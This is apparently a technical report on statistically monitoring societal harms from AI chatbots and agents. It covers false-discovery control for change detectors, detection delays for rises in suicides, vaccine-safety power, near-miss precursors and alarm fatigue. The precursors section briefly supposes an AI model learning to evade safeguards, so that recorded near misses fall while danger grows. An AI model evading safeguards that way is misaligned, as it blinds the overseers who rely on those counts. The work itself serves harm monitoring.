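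The proof of its guarantee is short. If the list has $R$ series, each of them has an e-value of at least $K/(\alpha R)$. Each false report adds $1/R$ to the false share, and $1/R$ is at most $\alpha/K$ times that series's e-value. The false share is therefore at most $\alpha/K$ times the sum of the e-values of all unchanged series. Each of those e-values has an expected value of at most one, and there are at most $K$ of them, so the expected false share is at most $\alpha$. The argument needs no assumption about dependence, because the expected value of a sum does not depend on how its parts are correlated.

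| Method | Evidence | Dependence between series that it tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | p-values or e-values | Any |
| BH | p-values | None, or positive |
| BH with the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction | p-values | Any |
| LORD++, an improved LORD | p-values | None, or positive |
| e-BH and e-LOND | e-values | Any |
| e-LORD | e-values | Any, if each e-value is still valid given past decisions |

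Even the methods that tolerate any dependence control only the average share of false discoveries, so a single list can have a much higher share. If the FDR is 10%, the chance that more than half of a list is false could be as high as 20%. Some methods limit this chance directly, which is called controlling the *false discovery exceedance*, but they generally need stronger evidence to report a discovery.

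### Error over patience

Change detectors such as CUSUM accumulate evidence from week to week, but limiting the FDR is difficult when they have a finite average run length (ARL). Dandapanthula and Ramdas proved that if nothing ever changes, an analyst who always publishes at the first report has an FDR of 100%. Waiting until the list has five series does not help, because all five would be false alarms.

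Controlling the FDR at each fixed date does not prevent this. In their simulations, they monitored 100 series for up to 400 observations with an error budget of 5%. One method they tested, a 2013 rule by Gandy and Lau, applies BH to CUSUM statistics and controls the FDR at any date chosen in advance. With no real changes, its FDR was about 5% at observations 100, 200 and 400, as intended. But 90.6% of the runs produced a false report at some point, so the FDR at the first report was 90.6%.

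Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose limiting the error relative to how long the analyst is prepared to wait. They define *error over patience* as

$$\text{EOP} = \sup \frac{\text{FDR at the time of reporting}}{\text{expected time until reporting}}$$

where the supremum, or worst case, is over all possible change dates and all rules for deciding when to report. If the EOP is at most $a$, any reporting rule with an expected duration of at most $B$ weeks has an FDR of at most $aB$. The analyst can stop at the first alarm, at the tenth, or when money runs out.

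Suppose the 200-series system will run for five years, or 260 weeks, and its FDR must be at most 10%. The EOP must then be at most $0.1/260$, or about 0.0004. With this EOP, the expected wait for the whole system's first false report is at least 2,600 weeks if nothing changes.

Their procedure, *e-d-BH*, keeps one e-detector for each series and applies the e-BH rule to the current values. It flags the top $r$ series for the largest $r$ at which

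$$M_{[r]} \ge \frac{K}{a r} = \frac{520{,}000}{r}$$

Suppose the three highest detectors stand at 300,000, 280,000 and 200,000, and the rest are far lower. The highest is below 520,000, the limit for one series, but the second exceeds 260,000, the limit for two, and the third exceeds 173,333, the limit for three. The procedure therefore flags all three. The Bonferroni version, *e-d-Bonferroni*, flags a series only if its detector reaches 520,000, so it flags none here. But it gives a stricter guarantee, because it limits the expected *number* of false reports.

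These thresholds are hundreds of times higher than the 1,000 that gives a single chart an ARL of 1,000 weeks, but the delay grows only with their logarithm. The table uses Lorden's approximation to estimate the delay for the fraud series when reports rise from 100 to 120 a week.

| Rule | Threshold | Delay, Poisson counts | Delay, variance of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate chart for each series | 1,000 | 3.7 weeks | 11.5 weeks |
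| e-d-BH, one series flagged | 520,000 | 7.0 weeks | 21.9 weeks |
| e-d-BH, 20 series flagged | 26,000 | 5.4 weeks | 16.9 weeks |

The delay nearly doubles for a single series, but the system goes from about ten false alarms a year to at most a 10% chance of any false report in five years if nothing changes.

#### What the guarantee requires

The proof resembles the one for e-BH, except that the e-detector for an unchanged series has an expected value of at most the time monitored, instead of at most one. The series don't need to be independent, but each e-detector must remain valid when the analyst can see the data from all the other series. Dandapanthula and Ramdas show why this matters with an example of two series in which the second always shows the first one's next value. Each looks normal by itself, but an analyst who watches the second can choose to stop just before the first jumps.

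Social outcomes have milder versions of this. One bank's fraud complaints may rise a week before the national figures, and hospital visits for an infection rise before deaths. The guarantee still holds if a shared shock hits all series in the same week and then vanishes, provided the model of each series allows for it. A year-long recession breaks the guarantee, because after the first few weeks anyone can predict that next week's counts will also be above the baseline.

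The guarantee also applies only to the list of series whose detectors are above the threshold at the time of reporting. If a detector falls back below the threshold, its series leaves the list. A permanent record of every series that was ever on the list could have a higher share of false entries.

#### How the procedures compare in simulations

With no real changes, e-d-BH had a false discovery rate (FDR) of 0.027 at its first report, within the 5% limit. The rule that controlled the FDR only at fixed dates had an FDR of 0.906. A stricter version of that rule, adjusted for 400 possible reporting times, had an FDR of 0.004. But when half of the 100 series rose by half a standard deviation, the stricter version needed 38 or 39 observations to make its first report, compared with 29 for e-d-BH.

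A separate experiment measured how long each method took to have at least 80% of the changed series on its list at the same time.

| Method | Chance of any false alarm, no changes | Delay, 10 series changed | Delay, 50 series changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-d-BH | 3.1% | 84.7 | 76.9 |
| e-d-Bonferroni | 3.1% | 103.8 | 112.0 |
| Separate charts | 97.0% | 61.3 | 67.9 |
| SHEREF | 5.9% | 77.1 | 68.3 |

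The delays are measured in observations. The separate charts were fastest because their threshold was adjusted for the length of monitoring but not for the number of series. The advantage of e-d-BH over e-d-Bonferroni grew with the number of changed series, since each extra series on the list lowers the threshold for the next. The two methods made their first reports at almost the same time, so e-d-BH offers little benefit when harms are expected to be isolated.

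These tests used normally distributed data and a known size of change. Dandapanthula and Ramdas also tried data with extreme outliers and a correlation of 0.5 between series, with detectors that used only whether each value was above or below its usual level. The FDR again stayed well below 5%. They also simulated counts that each depended on the previous one, as counts of fraud reports might, but they gave the detectors the exact formula for that dependence, which no real system would have.

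A Bayesian rule can raise false alarms if its prior overestimates how common changes are. When half of the series eventually changed, as its prior assumed, the rule made its first report after 26 observations on average, compared with 53 for e-d-BH, and only 3.8% of its reports were false. When no series changed, it made a false report in 95% of runs. Real harm from AI may be rare among the 200 outcomes, so a prior that expects many changes would be dangerous.

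Some methods detect a change without identifying which series changed. One of them adds up the CUSUM scores of all the series. When 25 of 50 series rose by 0.4 standard deviations, it raised an alarm after 8 observations, while e-d-BH took 27 at a similar ARL. When only five series changed, the summed score took 37 observations and e-d-BH took 44. A combined alarm could catch a harm spread too thinly across many series to show in any one of them, but a mild recession would also set it off.

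#### Fixed reporting dates

SHEREF, in the last row of the table, comes from *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* (Lee, Chen and Li, 2025). The method divides each Shiryaev–Roberts statistic by the time since monitoring began, which turns it into an e-value, and then applies e-BH. For 200 series and a 10% target, its threshold in week $t$ is $2{,}000t/r$. The threshold is 52,000/$r$ after half a year and reaches the 520,000/$r$ of e-d-BH in week 260.

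SHEREF detects changes sooner than e-d-BH because its threshold is lower, but it guarantees control of the false discovery rate (FDR) only at dates fixed in advance. In Dandapanthula and Ramdas's runs where no series changed, with a target of 5%, SHEREF's FDR was 0.15% at observation 400 but 5.9% when it first reported a change. An agency that publishes a list every quarter, regardless of the data, could use SHEREF. An agency that issues a warning as soon as a series crosses the threshold should use e-d-BH.

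Lee and colleagues' method, SHEREF, also lets series enter and leave the system, as long as the analyst sets a maximum number and does not choose the series by looking at future data. This matters for AI because products disappear and new kinds of complaint appear. In one simulation with a shared factor, they kept 100 series active for 30 time points and replaced each series once the method had flagged it. They counted a miss at every time point where a changed series went unflagged. With a 10% FDR target, SHEREF had about 466 misses, and the two existing methods had 826 and 1,368. SHEREF's highest FDR at any time was only 1.3%, so it was still very cautious. A boosted version cut the misses to 238 with an FDR of 8.1%, but its guarantee requires data that are independent over time and positively dependent across series.

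A third option gives an ordinary FDR limit at any reporting time, however long monitoring lasts. It replaces the e-detectors with e-processes that divide a fixed amount of evidence among all possible change dates, with smaller shares for later dates. With one natural choice of shares, a rise in the fraud series that began in week 260 would take about ten weeks to detect, compared with seven for e-d-BH. A rise that began in week 10 would take slightly less time to detect than with e-d-BH.

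### When harms differ in severity

The FDR counts a false report about spam complaints and a false report about suicides as equal errors. Suppose a list has 18 correct reports of minor complaints and two false reports of rising deaths. Only 10% of the reports are false, but they include every report about deaths. The correct minor reports also made the false ones more likely, because BH and related procedures require less evidence for each report as the list grows.

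The simplest remedy is to give deaths and other serious outcomes their own list with its own limit on errors, so that minor harms cannot lower the threshold for serious ones. Another remedy is to weight the errors. If a report about deaths has a weight of 10 and a minor complaint a weight of 1, the weighted false share of the list above is $20/38$, or 53%, which is over the limit. *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory* allows penalty weights like these in online testing.

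Weights can also make the system more sensitive to some series. If the weights average one, the analyst can multiply each e-detector by its weight before applying e-d-BH, and the FDR limit still holds because the expected total for the unchanged series is no larger than the proof allows. Suppose 20 grave outcomes have a weight of 5.5 and the other 180 have a weight of 0.5. If only one series is flagged, its threshold is about 95,000 for a grave outcome and 1.04 million for any other. For a series with a variance of 300 that rises from 100 to 120, the weights change the delay modestly, from 21.9 weeks to 19.1 for a grave outcome and to 23.1 for any other. The analyst must choose the weights before seeing the data, since raising the weight of a series that already looks bad would break the guarantee.

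Penalty weights raise the amount of evidence needed before the system reports a rise in deaths, whereas sensitivity weights lower it. The right choice depends on what happens after a report. If someone only checks hospital records, missing a real rise is much worse than wasting a day, so reports of severe outcomes should require less evidence. A system could use sensitivity weights to decide what to investigate, and keep a strict limit on the FWER for public warnings.

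The FDR also doesn't measure how many harms the system misses, so a list can meet its target by leaving out everything that is hard to detect. Weights help only a little, since they lower a threshold without adding data. The most serious outcomes often have the lowest counts, and in Dandapanthula and Ramdas's simulated counts, many of the series with low baselines were still undetected 100 observations after their rates had risen by 75%.

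## How small a harm can be detected, and how soon

By Lorden's approximation, CUSUM's average delay is the logarithm of its threshold divided by the average evidence it gains per week after the change. For Poisson counts, that gain is easy to calculate. Suppose a series has a baseline of $\lambda$ events a week and rises by a proportion $d$, so that $d = 0.05$ is a 5% rise. A week with $x$ events adds

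$$\ell = x\ln(1+d) - d\lambda$$

to the log of the evidence. After the rise, $x$ averages $\lambda(1+d)$. Substituting this gives the average weekly gain, and the delay for a threshold of $b$ is therefore

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln b}{\lambda\,[(1+d)\ln(1+d) - d]}$$

To keep its false discovery rate within 10% for five years, the 200-series system needs a threshold of 520,000 for flagging one series by itself. The natural logarithm of that threshold is 13.16.

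Suicide is a useful test case because it is serious and common. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) gives a provisional total of 48,789 suicides for 2025, or about 936 a week. The table compares two rises in suicides with a doubling of a rare outcome that normally occurs once every two weeks.

| Series | Baseline per week | Rise | Delay | Extra events before the alarm |
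|---|---|---|---|---|
| US suicides | 936 | 1% | 282 weeks | about 2,640 |
| US suicides | 936 | 5% | 11 weeks | about 535 |
| Rare outcome | 0.5 | 100% | 68 weeks | about 34 |

A 1% rise would take more than five years to detect, so even if it began on the first day of monitoring, the five-year programme would probably end without an alarm. By then about 2,400 more people would have died than expected.

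For a given percentage rise, the number of extra events before an alarm does not depend on the baseline rate. A higher baseline shortens the delay but produces extra events faster, and the two effects cancel out. If the rate doubles, about 34 extra events occur before the alarm, whether that takes two days or ten years. For small rises, halving the size of the rise doubles the number of extra events and quadruples the delay.

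### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the rate jumps to its new level and stays there, that the chart is designed for a rise of that size, and that weekly counts are independent and Poisson. It also assumes that the analyst knows the baseline exactly and receives every report immediately.

Even when all of this is true, the answer is approximate because the evidence usually jumps past the threshold instead of landing on it. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Gary Lorden's work, shows how to account for this overshoot. Wald's equation adds the average overshoot to the log threshold, and Lorden proved an upper limit on that average. With this limit, the average delay is at most 14 weeks for the 5% rise in suicides and 80 weeks for the doubling of the rare outcome. The delay can also be shorter than the formula predicts if the chart is already above zero when the change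 begins.

Overdispersion matters more. For a small rise, the evidence gained per week is roughly

$$\frac{(\text{extra events per week})^2}{2 \times \text{variance of the weekly count}}$$

so a variance three times the mean makes the delay about three times as long. The 5% rise in suicides would then take 34 weeks to detect and cost about 1,600 lives, and the 1% rise would take 16 years.

Detecting a small rise also requires a very accurate baseline. If the assumed baseline is 1% too low, evidence accumulates on the chart exactly as it would for a real 1% rise. *Changes in Suicide Rates in the United States From 2022 to 2023* (Garnett and Zehner, 2025) reports that the US suicide rate rose from 2003 to 2018 and then showed no significant change up to 2023. An analyst who extended the earlier trend would have set the baseline too high and could have missed a real harm. The rate among people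 aged 10 to 24 has moved even more. It rose 62% between 2007 and 2021, or about 3.5% a year, and then declined, according to the CDC's *Differences in Suicide Rates, by Race and Ethnicity and Age Group*. A 1% effect of chatbots would be very hard to find in a series that moves this much for other reasons.

Late records add to the delay. Cisewski, Ahmad and Rossen (2025), in *Timeliness of Death Certificate Data by Jurisdiction and Selected Causes of Death*, measured how soon US death records became available for analysis in 2023. For suicides, 33% of records were available after four weeks, 78% after eight and 93% after 16. The share did not reach 95% until week 19, whereas for deaths from all causes it passed 95% in week seven. Suicide records take longer partly because these deaths often require an investigation of the scene or laboratory tests.

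If the system waits until 95% of records have arrived, detecting a 5% rise takes about 30 weeks instead of 11, and the number of extra deaths before detection goes from 535 to about 1,400. Nowcasting, which estimates the full count from the records received so far, could shorten the wait. But the correction for missing records would have to be accurate to well within 5%, or its error would be as large as the rise being measured.

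### Harm confined to a few users

National totals dilute a harm that affects only some people. If users of a product normally account for a share $s$ of all events and the product multiplies their risk by $R$, the national total rises by

$$d = s(R-1)$$

Suppose the users of a companion chatbot account for 1% of US suicides, or about nine a week, and the chatbot doubles their risk. The national total rises by 1%, which takes 282 weeks to detect, after 2,640 extra deaths. If the system could count suicides among the users alone, it would detect the doubling in under four weeks, after about 34 extra deaths.

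If the user group were a tenth as large, detecting the harm would take about 540 years using the national total and 36 weeks using a count of users alone.

Death certificates don't record which chatbots a person used, so counting deaths among users would require linking company records with death records. Without that link, the system can only group deaths by characteristics on the certificate, such as age and sex. Grouping reduces the dilution but doesn't remove it, because most people in an affected age group may never have used the product.

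### When splitting a series helps

The CDC's *10 Leading Causes of Death, United States, 2024* lists 5,915 suicides among people aged 15 to 24 and 487 among those aged 10 to 14. That is about 113 and 9 a week, out of a national total of 934 a week.

Suppose the system tracks nine subgroups for each outcome as well as the national total, so that it has 2,000 series instead of 200. Under Dandapanthula and Ramdas's procedure, the threshold for flagging one of them rises from 520,000 to 5.2 million, which increases the delay for any one series by about 17%.

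The table compares the delays in weeks. For a rise at all ages, the last column uses the series for ages 15 to 24.

| Real change | National total, 200 series | National total, 2,000 series | Age group, 2,000 series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% rise at ages 15–24 | 48 | 57 | 7 |
| 20% rise at ages 10–14 | about 7,100 | about 8,300 | 88 |
| 5% rise at all ages | 11 | 13 | 111 |

Splitting the national total by age group cuts the delay in detecting a harm to 15- to 24-year-olds from 48 weeks to seven, which saves about 930 lives if someone stops the harm as soon as the alarm comes. It also makes a harm to children aged 10 to 14 detectable, although detection still takes 88 weeks. If the harm affects all ages equally, monitoring only the age groups would be a serious mistake, but also monitoring the national total adds only two weeks to the delay.

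The benefit disappears if the groups become narrower than the harm. Suppose the analyst also divides each age group into ten regions, giving 20,000 series, and the 20% rise affects people aged 15 to 24 in every region. Each regional series for that age group has about 11 suicides a week, and detecting the rise in a given series takes about 84 weeks. Most of the added delay comes from dividing the same evidence among ten series, and only a small part comes from the extra tests.

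Splitting by product works the same way for complaints. If ten chatbots each receive one complaint a week about advice on self-harm and an update doubles the rate for one of them, the combined total rises by 10% and takes about 270 weeks to trigger an alarm. A separate series for that chatbot takes about 40 weeks.

Very small groups also make baselines unreliable. *Mapping the applications and methodological characteristics of the TreeScan method in pharmacovigilance* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews 44 studies that used or developed tree-based scans. It cites simulations in which small samples led to inaccurate alerts, too many false positives and the removal of very rare outcomes from the analysis. The cause was background counts of zero, which give no usable estimate of how many events to expect. If a group that has never had a complaint receives one, it could be the start of a real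 problem, or complaints could normally occur there at a rate too low to measure.

### Power to detect rare vaccine side effects

Vaccine researchers calculate statistical power before they start monitoring, so their studies show what a real system is likely to detect. In *Implementing near real-time vaccine safety surveillance using the Clinical Practice Research Datalink*, Leite, Thomas and Andrews (2017) tested a system that used British family doctors' records, which cover about 7% of the UK population. They looked for Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, among people aged 65 and over in the six weeks after flu vaccination.

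In the 2013–14 season, the records contained 533,110 vaccinations. At the usual rate of the disorder, that many people would have 1.89 cases in those six weeks. The table shows the power of MaxSPRT, the maximised sequential test, over the whole season. It gives ranges because the power depends on whether the test required one, two or four cases before an alarm.

| True risk compared with normal | Power |
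|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 13–16% |
| 2 times | 25–33% |
| 3 times | 55–65% |
| 4 times | 78–86% |
| 5 times | 91–95% |

The system raised no alarm, but it would have raised none at least two thirds of the time even if the vaccine had doubled the risk. The absence of an alarm is evidence against a fivefold increase, but only weak evidence against a doubling. In a study this small, MaxSPRT needs a score of about 3 to raise an alarm. By the delay formula, a doubled risk would reach that score after about eight expected cases, four times the number expected that season.

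Requiring four cases, in line with Kulldorff and Silva's advice, gave the highest figure in each range. For a doubling, it raised power from 25% to 33%.

Leite and colleagues also monitored seizures with fever, a known side effect of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. With 11.3 cases expected in a year, they had an 80% chance of detecting a risk 2.5 times normal. MaxSPRT detected the effect, but a version of the test that compared different periods after the same children's vaccinations narrowly missed it.

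A larger population makes harm easier to detect, but the alarm may still come too late to be useful. Maro, Fryback and colleagues (2014), in *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza*, simulated monitoring of 4.3 million vaccinated people in the United States. A vaccine that caused 40 extra cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome per million doses most often triggered an alarm six months after vaccination began, and in 10% of the simulations it never triggered one. In the mild pandemic they simulated, most vaccinations took place before regulators could respond.

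#### Extra cases or a percentage rise

Power also depends on whether the analyst measures harm as a percentage rise or as a number of extra cases. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to assessing drug safety evidence, notes that a higher background rate can increase a study's power. Maro, Nguyen and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical Power for Postlicensure Medical Product Safety Data Mining*, found the reverse. Both are right, because a 10% rise is easier to detect in a common outcome, where it involves more extra cases, while ten extra cases are easier to detect in a rare outcome, where ordinary variation is smaller.

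The 2017 study simulated a tree-based scan of more than 6,000 diagnoses after vaccination. With 500,000 vaccinated people, the scan had at least 98% power to detect one extra case per 10,000 for every outcome tested. The outcomes ranged from fainting, at about 96 cases per million doses, to optic neuritis, an inflammation of the optic nerve, at 0.3 per million.

When the scan counted cases over a period twice as long as the real period of risk, the extra time diluted the effect, and the scan's power to detect fainting fell from 98% to 29%. For AI the period of risk is usually unknown, because a chatbot could affect someone in one evening or over a year of daily use.

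Maro and colleagues also found that a general rise in medical visits can cause false alarms. If all diagnoses rose by 5% for reasons unrelated to the vaccine, the standard scan's false alarm rate went from 5% to 24%, and if they rose by 10%, it reached 98%. A version that adjusts for the total number of diagnoses kept the rate at 5%. However, when all diagnoses rose by 50%, that version's power to detect the extra fainting cases fell from 97% to 59%, so controlling false alarms this way meant missing more harms.

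### When nothing has happened yet

If an event has not occurred in $n$ independent uses, its risk could still be above zero. Suppose the true risk is $p$ per use. The chance of seeing no events is $(1-p)^n$, which is close to $e^{-np}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the *rule of three*: after $n$ uses without an event, the upper 95% confidence limit for the risk is about $3/n$.

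*Comparison design and evaluation power in cohort and self-controlled case series designs* (Sato, Kawazoe and colleagues, 2024) notes that vaccine trials typically include from a few thousand to 10,000 people, while later safety studies may look for side effects that affect a few people per 100,000. If a trial of 10,000 people finds no cases of a side effect, the upper limit on its risk is 30 per 100,000. If the true risk were 3 per 100,000, 74% of such trials would find no cases.

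The limit is even less reassuring for a heavily used product. If a company tests a chatbot in 10,000 conversations and finds no dangerous answers, the rate could still be 3 in 10,000. With 100 million conversations a week, that would mean 30,000 dangerous answers a week. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the company would need three million test conversations without a dangerous answer.

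The test conversations must also resemble real use, and the testers must recognise every dangerous answer. If they recognise only one in ten, the limit is ten times higher.

### Catastrophes, precursors and single cases

The rule of three also works for periods of time. If a particular kind of AI catastrophe has not happened in the four years since ChatGPT's release, the upper limit on its rate is three in four years, or 0.75 a year, which rules out very little. The calculation also assumes a constant risk, but companies keep releasing more capable models and giving them more autonomy.

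A change detector cannot warn of a first catastrophe in advance, because a series of zeros contains no evidence of a rise. Even the first catastrophe might not trigger an alarm. On a chart designed to detect a doubling, each event multiplies the evidence by at most two, so reaching an alarm threshold of 520,000 takes at least 19 events. A chart designed to detect a much larger increase would respond sooner, but still only after the harm. Requiring at least three to six events before an alarm helps in vaccine monitoring, but it would make no sense here because it would mean waiting for several catastrophes.

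One alternative is to monitor *precursors*, which are more frequent events that sometimes lead to the serious harm. One kind is the *near miss*, in which a safeguard or luck prevented the harm. Suppose safeguards stop AI agents from taking a dangerous action ten times a week, and one attempt in 1,000 gets past them and causes a disaster. If attempts doubled, monitoring them would trigger an alarm in about 3.4 weeks, with an expected 0.03 extra disasters by then. Detecting the same doubling by counting only disasters would take about 65 years.

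Suicide attempts are an example of a precursor. The CDC's *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts* cites an estimate that 2.9 million people in the United States attempted suicide in 2024, about 60 for each suicide death. That estimate comes from self-reports, but emergency departments can track trends in attempts almost in real time, without waiting for death certificates.

Precursor counts can mislead when their relationship with the harm changes. Emergency visits for suspected suicide attempts fell in spring 2020, early in the pandemic, but attempts themselves may not have fallen, because some people may have avoided hospitals. Better logging of AI agents would increase recorded near misses even if the agents behaved no differently, and a model that learned to evade the safeguards would reduce the count while becoming more dangerous. Some disasters may have no recognisable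 precursor.

Investigators can examine a single case even if no series has risen. They can use chat records, software logs and interviews to establish what the system did, which safeguards failed and whether other users face the same fault. After the Cruise accident of October 2023, for example, investigators could ask why the car had kept moving without waiting for a statistically significant rise.

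One case cannot show how common a fault is, but it can help analysts decide what to count. If investigators find that a chatbot's safeguards weaken in very long conversations, the company can search its records for similar conversations and calculate how often the failure occurs. It then has a new outcome series, with a known number of conversations that could have led to the harm. The original case should not count as evidence in that series, because it was the reason for choosing what to measure.

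## Alarm fatigue and the sorting of alarms

Someone has to look into each alarm, and in a large monitoring system most alarms are false. *Alarm fatigue* is people's tendency to respond less often or more slowly as false alarms accumulate. It can cancel out the benefit of a sensitive detector, because people leave real alarms unread along with false ones.

Most of the evidence comes from hospitals. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every bedside monitor alarm in five intensive care units for 31 days. The monitors raised 2.56 million alarms, of which 381,560 made a sound, or 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Experts checked 12,671 of the heart-rhythm alarms and found that 88.8% were false. The paper also describes a patient who died in 2010. The patient's monitor had raised several low-heart-rate alarms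 before the heart stopped, but no one working on the unit that day remembered hearing them.

### Measured and assumed effects

Alarm counts don't show how much the load changes people's behaviour. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) measured this for 112 primary care clinicians whose software reminded them about care such as vaccines and cancer screening. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept each one, so two extra reminders would roughly halve acceptance. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year.

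Ancker and colleagues used repeated alerts as a proxy for uninformative ones because they couldn't review over a million alerts by hand. They also compared clinicians who happened to receive different numbers of reminders, so differences between the clinicians' patients may explain part of the effect. They found no sign that clinicians tired of a new reminder over time. In earlier studies, clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts, but a review of those studies found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share overridden.

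When alarms became more frequent in three Swedish emergency departments, responses to the most urgent ones slowed only slightly. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, counted 396,011 alarms in two months. They estimated that 100 extra alarms in an hour added less than a second to the median response time of 11 seconds for high-severity alarms, and about 21 seconds to the median of 132 seconds for low-severity alarms. They could not separate true alarms from false ones.

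Slow responses may also reflect good judgement. A 2017 study used video to time nurses' responses to alarms at a children's hospital in Philadelphia. AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017) reports that fewer than 1% of the alarms required action. CHOP Research Institute's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports that the nurses responded to those alarms in under a minute on average. The average for all alarms was at least seven minutes, so the nurses seem to have been good at guessing which ones mattered. An analyst looking at 200 charts has fewer clues than a nurse who knows the patient.

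Experiments that vary the share of false alarms have had conflicting results. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites driving simulator studies in which more false alarms made drivers less likely to heed a warning, and others in which drivers heeded warnings equally often at different false alarm rates. It is reasonable to assume that false alarms reduce attention, but no hospital or driving study gives a figure that would apply to a team monitoring social outcomes.

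### Thirty-five thousand alerts a week

Public health surveillance has a similar problem. Coletta and Zhou (2019) report in *What Can You Really Do with 35,000 Statistical Alerts a Week Anyways?* that the US national version of ESSENCE, the tool that tracks emergency visits, produces about 35,000 statistical alerts a week. They write that practitioners frequently ignore the alerts altogether because there are so many. They don't measure how often this happens, or whether practitioners would read more of a shorter list.

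The Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University, which collects public health data from across the United States, turned off its alerting system. According to the group's *Alerting Systems are Incompatible with Modern Public Health Data Monitoring* (2024), a standard rule for setting thresholds missed important events in data that didn't suit the rule, and tuning hundreds of signals by hand was too tedious.

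### How many alarms are real

Suppose five of the 200 series in the running example really change during a year. At a threshold of 1%, the system raises about 104 false alarms. If it has 80% power, it detects four of the five changes, so the positive predictive value is

$$\frac{5 \times 0.8}{5 \times 0.8 + 104} = \frac{4}{108} \approx 3.7\%$$

Staff would investigate about 26 false alarms for every real one. If 50 series changed instead of five, 28% of the same test's alarms would be real.

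The table shows the effect of the threshold if each real change resembles the rise in fraud reports from 100 to 120 a week. It counts a change as detected if an alarm comes within four weeks, and counts only one alarm for each change.

| Threshold | False alarms a year | Power within four weeks | Real changes detected, out of 5 | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 520 | 97% | 4.8 | 0.9% |
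| 1% | 104 | 81% | 4.0 | 3.7% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 42% | 2.1 | 17% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 15% | 0.8 | 42% |

At the strictest threshold, nearly half of the alarms are real, but the system usually misses at least four of the five changes in the first month. A high positive predictive value is therefore a poor target by itself.

An alarm can also have a low predictive value and still miss most cases. *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure (2026)* discusses an AI model that many US hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it raised alerts in 18% of them. Only 12% of those alerts were correct, and the model missed two thirds of the sepsis cases.

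### Setting the threshold from staff time

A team can start with the number of alarms it is able to investigate and work backwards. If it can investigate $C$ alarms a year, expects $D$ of them to be real, and the system runs $T$ tests a year, the threshold for each test is

$$\alpha = \frac{C - D}{T}$$

Suppose the team has time for one investigation a week, or 52 a year, and sets aside five for real changes. The threshold is then $47/10{,}400$, or about 0.45%. The fraud series would trigger an alarm at 128 reports, and the team would have about a two-thirds chance of detecting within four weeks that reports had risen to 120. If that chance is too low, the team needs more staff, better data or a more efficient detector.

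The formula gives an average, but false alarms don't arrive evenly. Even if the series are independent, about three weeks a year would have three or more false alarms. Correlated series produce larger bursts. The team therefore needs a queue that puts the most serious outcomes first. It also needs some spare time for real changes that turn out to be uninteresting, such as those caused by a new complaint form.

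The team should also count the false alarms its method produces on past data. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) does this for a system that uses sound to warn drivers of hidden hazards. A nominal error rate of 1% produced 58 false alarms per hour of safe driving. That figure is rough because it comes from only about six minutes of recordings, but it shows that a small error rate can still produce many false alarms when a system tests constantly.

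### Ranking instead of fixed thresholds

A ranked list lets staff start with the most unusual results and stop when they run out of time. Coletta and Zhou ranked the ESSENCE alerts by features such as the size of the count, its distance from the expected value and the number of recent alerts for the same county and syndrome. They reviewed the top 20 and contacted the local health departments if anything looked odd. Some of the clusters they found were new to those departments, including one involving children who had been exposed to a bat at a summer camp.

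Ranking works only if scores from different series are comparable. Delphi receives 3 to 4 million data points a day, and older methods gave about 14,000 of them the same top score. *Outlier Ranking in Large-Scale Public Health Streams* (Joshi, Townes and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that cut that number to about 21.

The method scores each data point by its distance from the expected value. It then groups neighbouring regions, such as counties in the same state, and finds the highest score in each group on each day of a four-week period. A new point ranks highly only if its score is extreme among these daily maximums. If the model of ordinary variation fits badly and often gives high scores, the maximums are high too, so a routine error is less likely to reach the top of the list.

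Staff reviewed the top 20 to 25 points each day and found events worth investigating 9.1 times as fast as volunteers who had looked through the data without a detection method. In a one-week comparison, staff found four times as many events in the top ten points as in ten random points from the older method's list of tied points.

#### The 54-fold gain in speed

Delphi later built a full monitoring system around this method. Joshi, Gormley and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System*, tested it for three months on up to 5 million data points a day. The three data reviewers who used it had helped design it. Each row of the ranked list opens to show a map and a chart, which let the reviewer compare a region with its neighbours, its state and the country. The reviewer records the type and severity of each event and can combine several events into a larger one,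 such as repeated spikes in respiratory illness across Puerto Rico.

The reviewers recorded events 54 times as fast as with the previous system and five times as fast as with a prototype that showed only the ranked charts (six times, according to the paper's conclusion). The first two figures imply that the prototype was about 11 times as fast as the previous system, close to the 9.1 measured earlier. The rest of the gain seems to come from the new interface.

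The 54-fold gain is relative to searching a dashboard by hand, often guided by the news, although the paper describes it as a comparison with traditional alerts. The reviewers had already abandoned alerts because there were thousands a day. The gain also measures how fast three people recorded events, many of which were data errors, and not how much sooner anyone stopped an outbreak.

When alarms are ranked, staff never see those below the point where they stop. *Reducing Alert Fatigue Through AI Ranking*, the version published in 2026, acknowledges that reviewers missed far more events this way than by misjudging them. A reviewer may also stop early after several dull rows. A slow harm could rank 30th every week and never get attention, so a team should also review a random sample from further down the list.

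Delphi's scores increase with a region's population, and Coletta and Zhou's ranking favours large counts. Their top 5% of alerts averaged 27 visits a day, compared with five for the rest. Rare but grave harms from AI would rank low under either scoring rule unless severity also counted. A ranked list also has no built-in limit on false alarms, because something always comes first, even when nothing has changed.

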